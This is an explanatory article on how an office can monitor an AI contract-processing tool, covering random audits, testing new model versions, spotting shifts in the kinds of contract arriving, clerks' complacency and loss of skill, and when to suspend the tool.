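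Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review and release the code, so faster writing mostly lengthens the queue of code waiting for them. Their study wasn't a randomised trial, and programmers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, but other evidence points the same way. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more code but completed tasks and product features at about the same rate. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that average review time rose from 7 days to 10.5.

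If a manager has to approve every contract, the office should time each one from start to approval, because a clerk who finishes twice as many contracts a day may only leave more of them waiting for the manager.

### Auditing the answers nobody checks

The office should keep checking a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept without review, as Kiyani and colleagues' method does, because it would otherwise have no record of the errors in them. The sample has to be random because clerks who choose what to audit will pick answers that look odd and miss errors that look plausible.

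Suppose the tool is right on 95% of short contracts with clean scans, and the office accepts those answers unchecked. Each quarter the office audits 100 of them and goes back to checking everything if it finds ten or more errors. The audit has a 3% chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 5%, and a 94% chance of detecting the problem if the rate has risen to 15%.

These chances hold only if the auditor finds every error. If an ordinary check catches 80% of them, the chance of detecting the rise drops to 77%. The auditor should therefore work through each contract by hand before looking at the tool's answer. That takes an hour per contract, or 100 hours a quarter.

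The size of this audit hardly depends on how many contracts the office handles, so it is a much greater burden for a small office. Skipping the check saves 6.4 minutes per contract when the tool is right on 95% of them. An office that accepts 1,000 answers a quarter without checking them saves 107 hours but spends nearly all of them on the audit, so it might as well check every answer. With 10,000 answers a quarter, the same audit takes less than a tenth of the time saved.

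The office has no record of how the tool performs on contracts it doesn't give to the tool. It can get one by running the tool on a sample of them, which takes 2 minutes per contract, and comparing the results with the answers the clerk has already produced. These checks would show whether a later version of the tool can handle long contracts.

### New versions and new kinds of contract

A newer model can be worse at a particular job. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented legal citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

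The office should keep its 200 trial contracts and run every new version on them before switching. It should compare the results for each kind of contract separately, because a version that does better overall can do worse where errors do the most damage. For example, a new version might get 90 of the 200 right instead of 80, but only 48 of the 60 short contracts with clean scans instead of 54. If the office accepts those answers unchecked, it will let through about twice as many errors as before. It should also ask the supplier to tell it when the model changes, so that it knows when to repeat the test.

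Reliability can also fall because the mix of contracts changes, even if the tool doesn't. The office can spot this without knowing the right answers by tracking how many contracts of each kind arrive and how many pass the cut-off. Similarly, counting recalls quickly revealed that the thresholds in Google's breast screening system were badly set.

A new kind of contract is harder to notice if it looks like an old one. If leases make up 5% of the answers accepted unchecked, a random audit of 100 will include about five, so the tool could get most leases wrong without triggering the alarm. Clerks should do any new kind of contract by hand, with the tool running in the background, until the office has enough results to judge the tool on that kind separately.

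### Whether people notice a decline

An office might hope that its clerks would notice if the tool got worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Afterwards, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of its verdicts and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

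Participants needed many cases to notice a fall. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had only about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point fall within 20 cases. After 100 cases, participants had an even chance of reporting a fall of 4.6 points if the aid had started at 90%, or 2.5 points if it had started at 75%.

The lower figure partly reflects false alarms. Under the model, after 100 cases with an aid that started at 75%, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline that hadn't happened. For an aid that started at 90%, the chance was about 9%. People seem to give a tool with a good record the benefit of the doubt, so they raise fewer false alarms but take longer to notice small declines.

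Noticing a decline would also be harder for the clerks than it was for the participants, who were looking for one and checked every verdict. Clerks have other work and never see the errors in answers they accept unchecked. The office should bring the next audit forward if clerks complain, but it shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that the tool still works.

### Losing the habit of checking, and the skill

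Clerks may also check the tool's answers less as they get used to it. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a simulated drone while an aid warned them of threats in photographs. Its warnings were right 70% of the time. In the first 25 trials, the students acted on 29% of the warnings without looking at the photographs. That share rose to 54% in the last 25. They detected threats about as well as before and steered better, so checking less was partly a sensible use of their time. But a catch rate measured in the first week of testing may overstate the share of errors clerks will catch in the sixth month.

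The office can measure the catch rate again by planting some of the tool's past errors in the clerks' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The office should tell clerks that it plants errors and, before the contracts go out, remove any that they missed.

People may also get worse at doing the work without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. One explanation is that the doctors came to depend on the marks and searched less well without them.

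The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the drop. Critics also suggested other causes, such as a heavier workload after the AI was introduced. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get out of the habit of searching carefully. The result is reason to watch for the problem, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

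Loss of skill can make a tool look better than it is. If clerks who rarely read a whole contract come to need 80 minutes for one instead of 60, the tool's break-even reliability falls from 48% to about 36%. The tool then seems to save the office more time, but only because the clerks now take longer over every contract they do by hand. The office should keep its original timings for comparison and give every clerk some contracts to do by hand each month. The audit can supply these contracts.

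### When to suspend use

Suspending use can mean checking every answer again or returning to hand work, depending on what has failed. If ten or more errors turn up in an audit of 100 unchecked answers, the office should check everything in that group until it has found the cause. It should do the same if the share of contracts that pass the cut-off changes suddenly, or if it learns that the supplier has replaced the model without notice.

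Checking won't help if the clerks can no longer find the errors. On short contracts, where the tool is right 70% of the time, using it and checking the answer takes longer than hand work if clerks catch fewer than about a third of the errors. If the test with planted errors shows a catch rate that low, the office should do these contracts by hand. It should do the same if a missed error turns out to lose the office far more time than the 200 minutes it had assumed, at least until it has recalculated the cut-offs.

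The office needs new evidence before it goes back to accepting answers without checking them, because the tool or the mix of work may have changed since the earlier record. If each missed error loses the office 200 minutes, a new sample of 100 answers with no more than five wrong would be enough.
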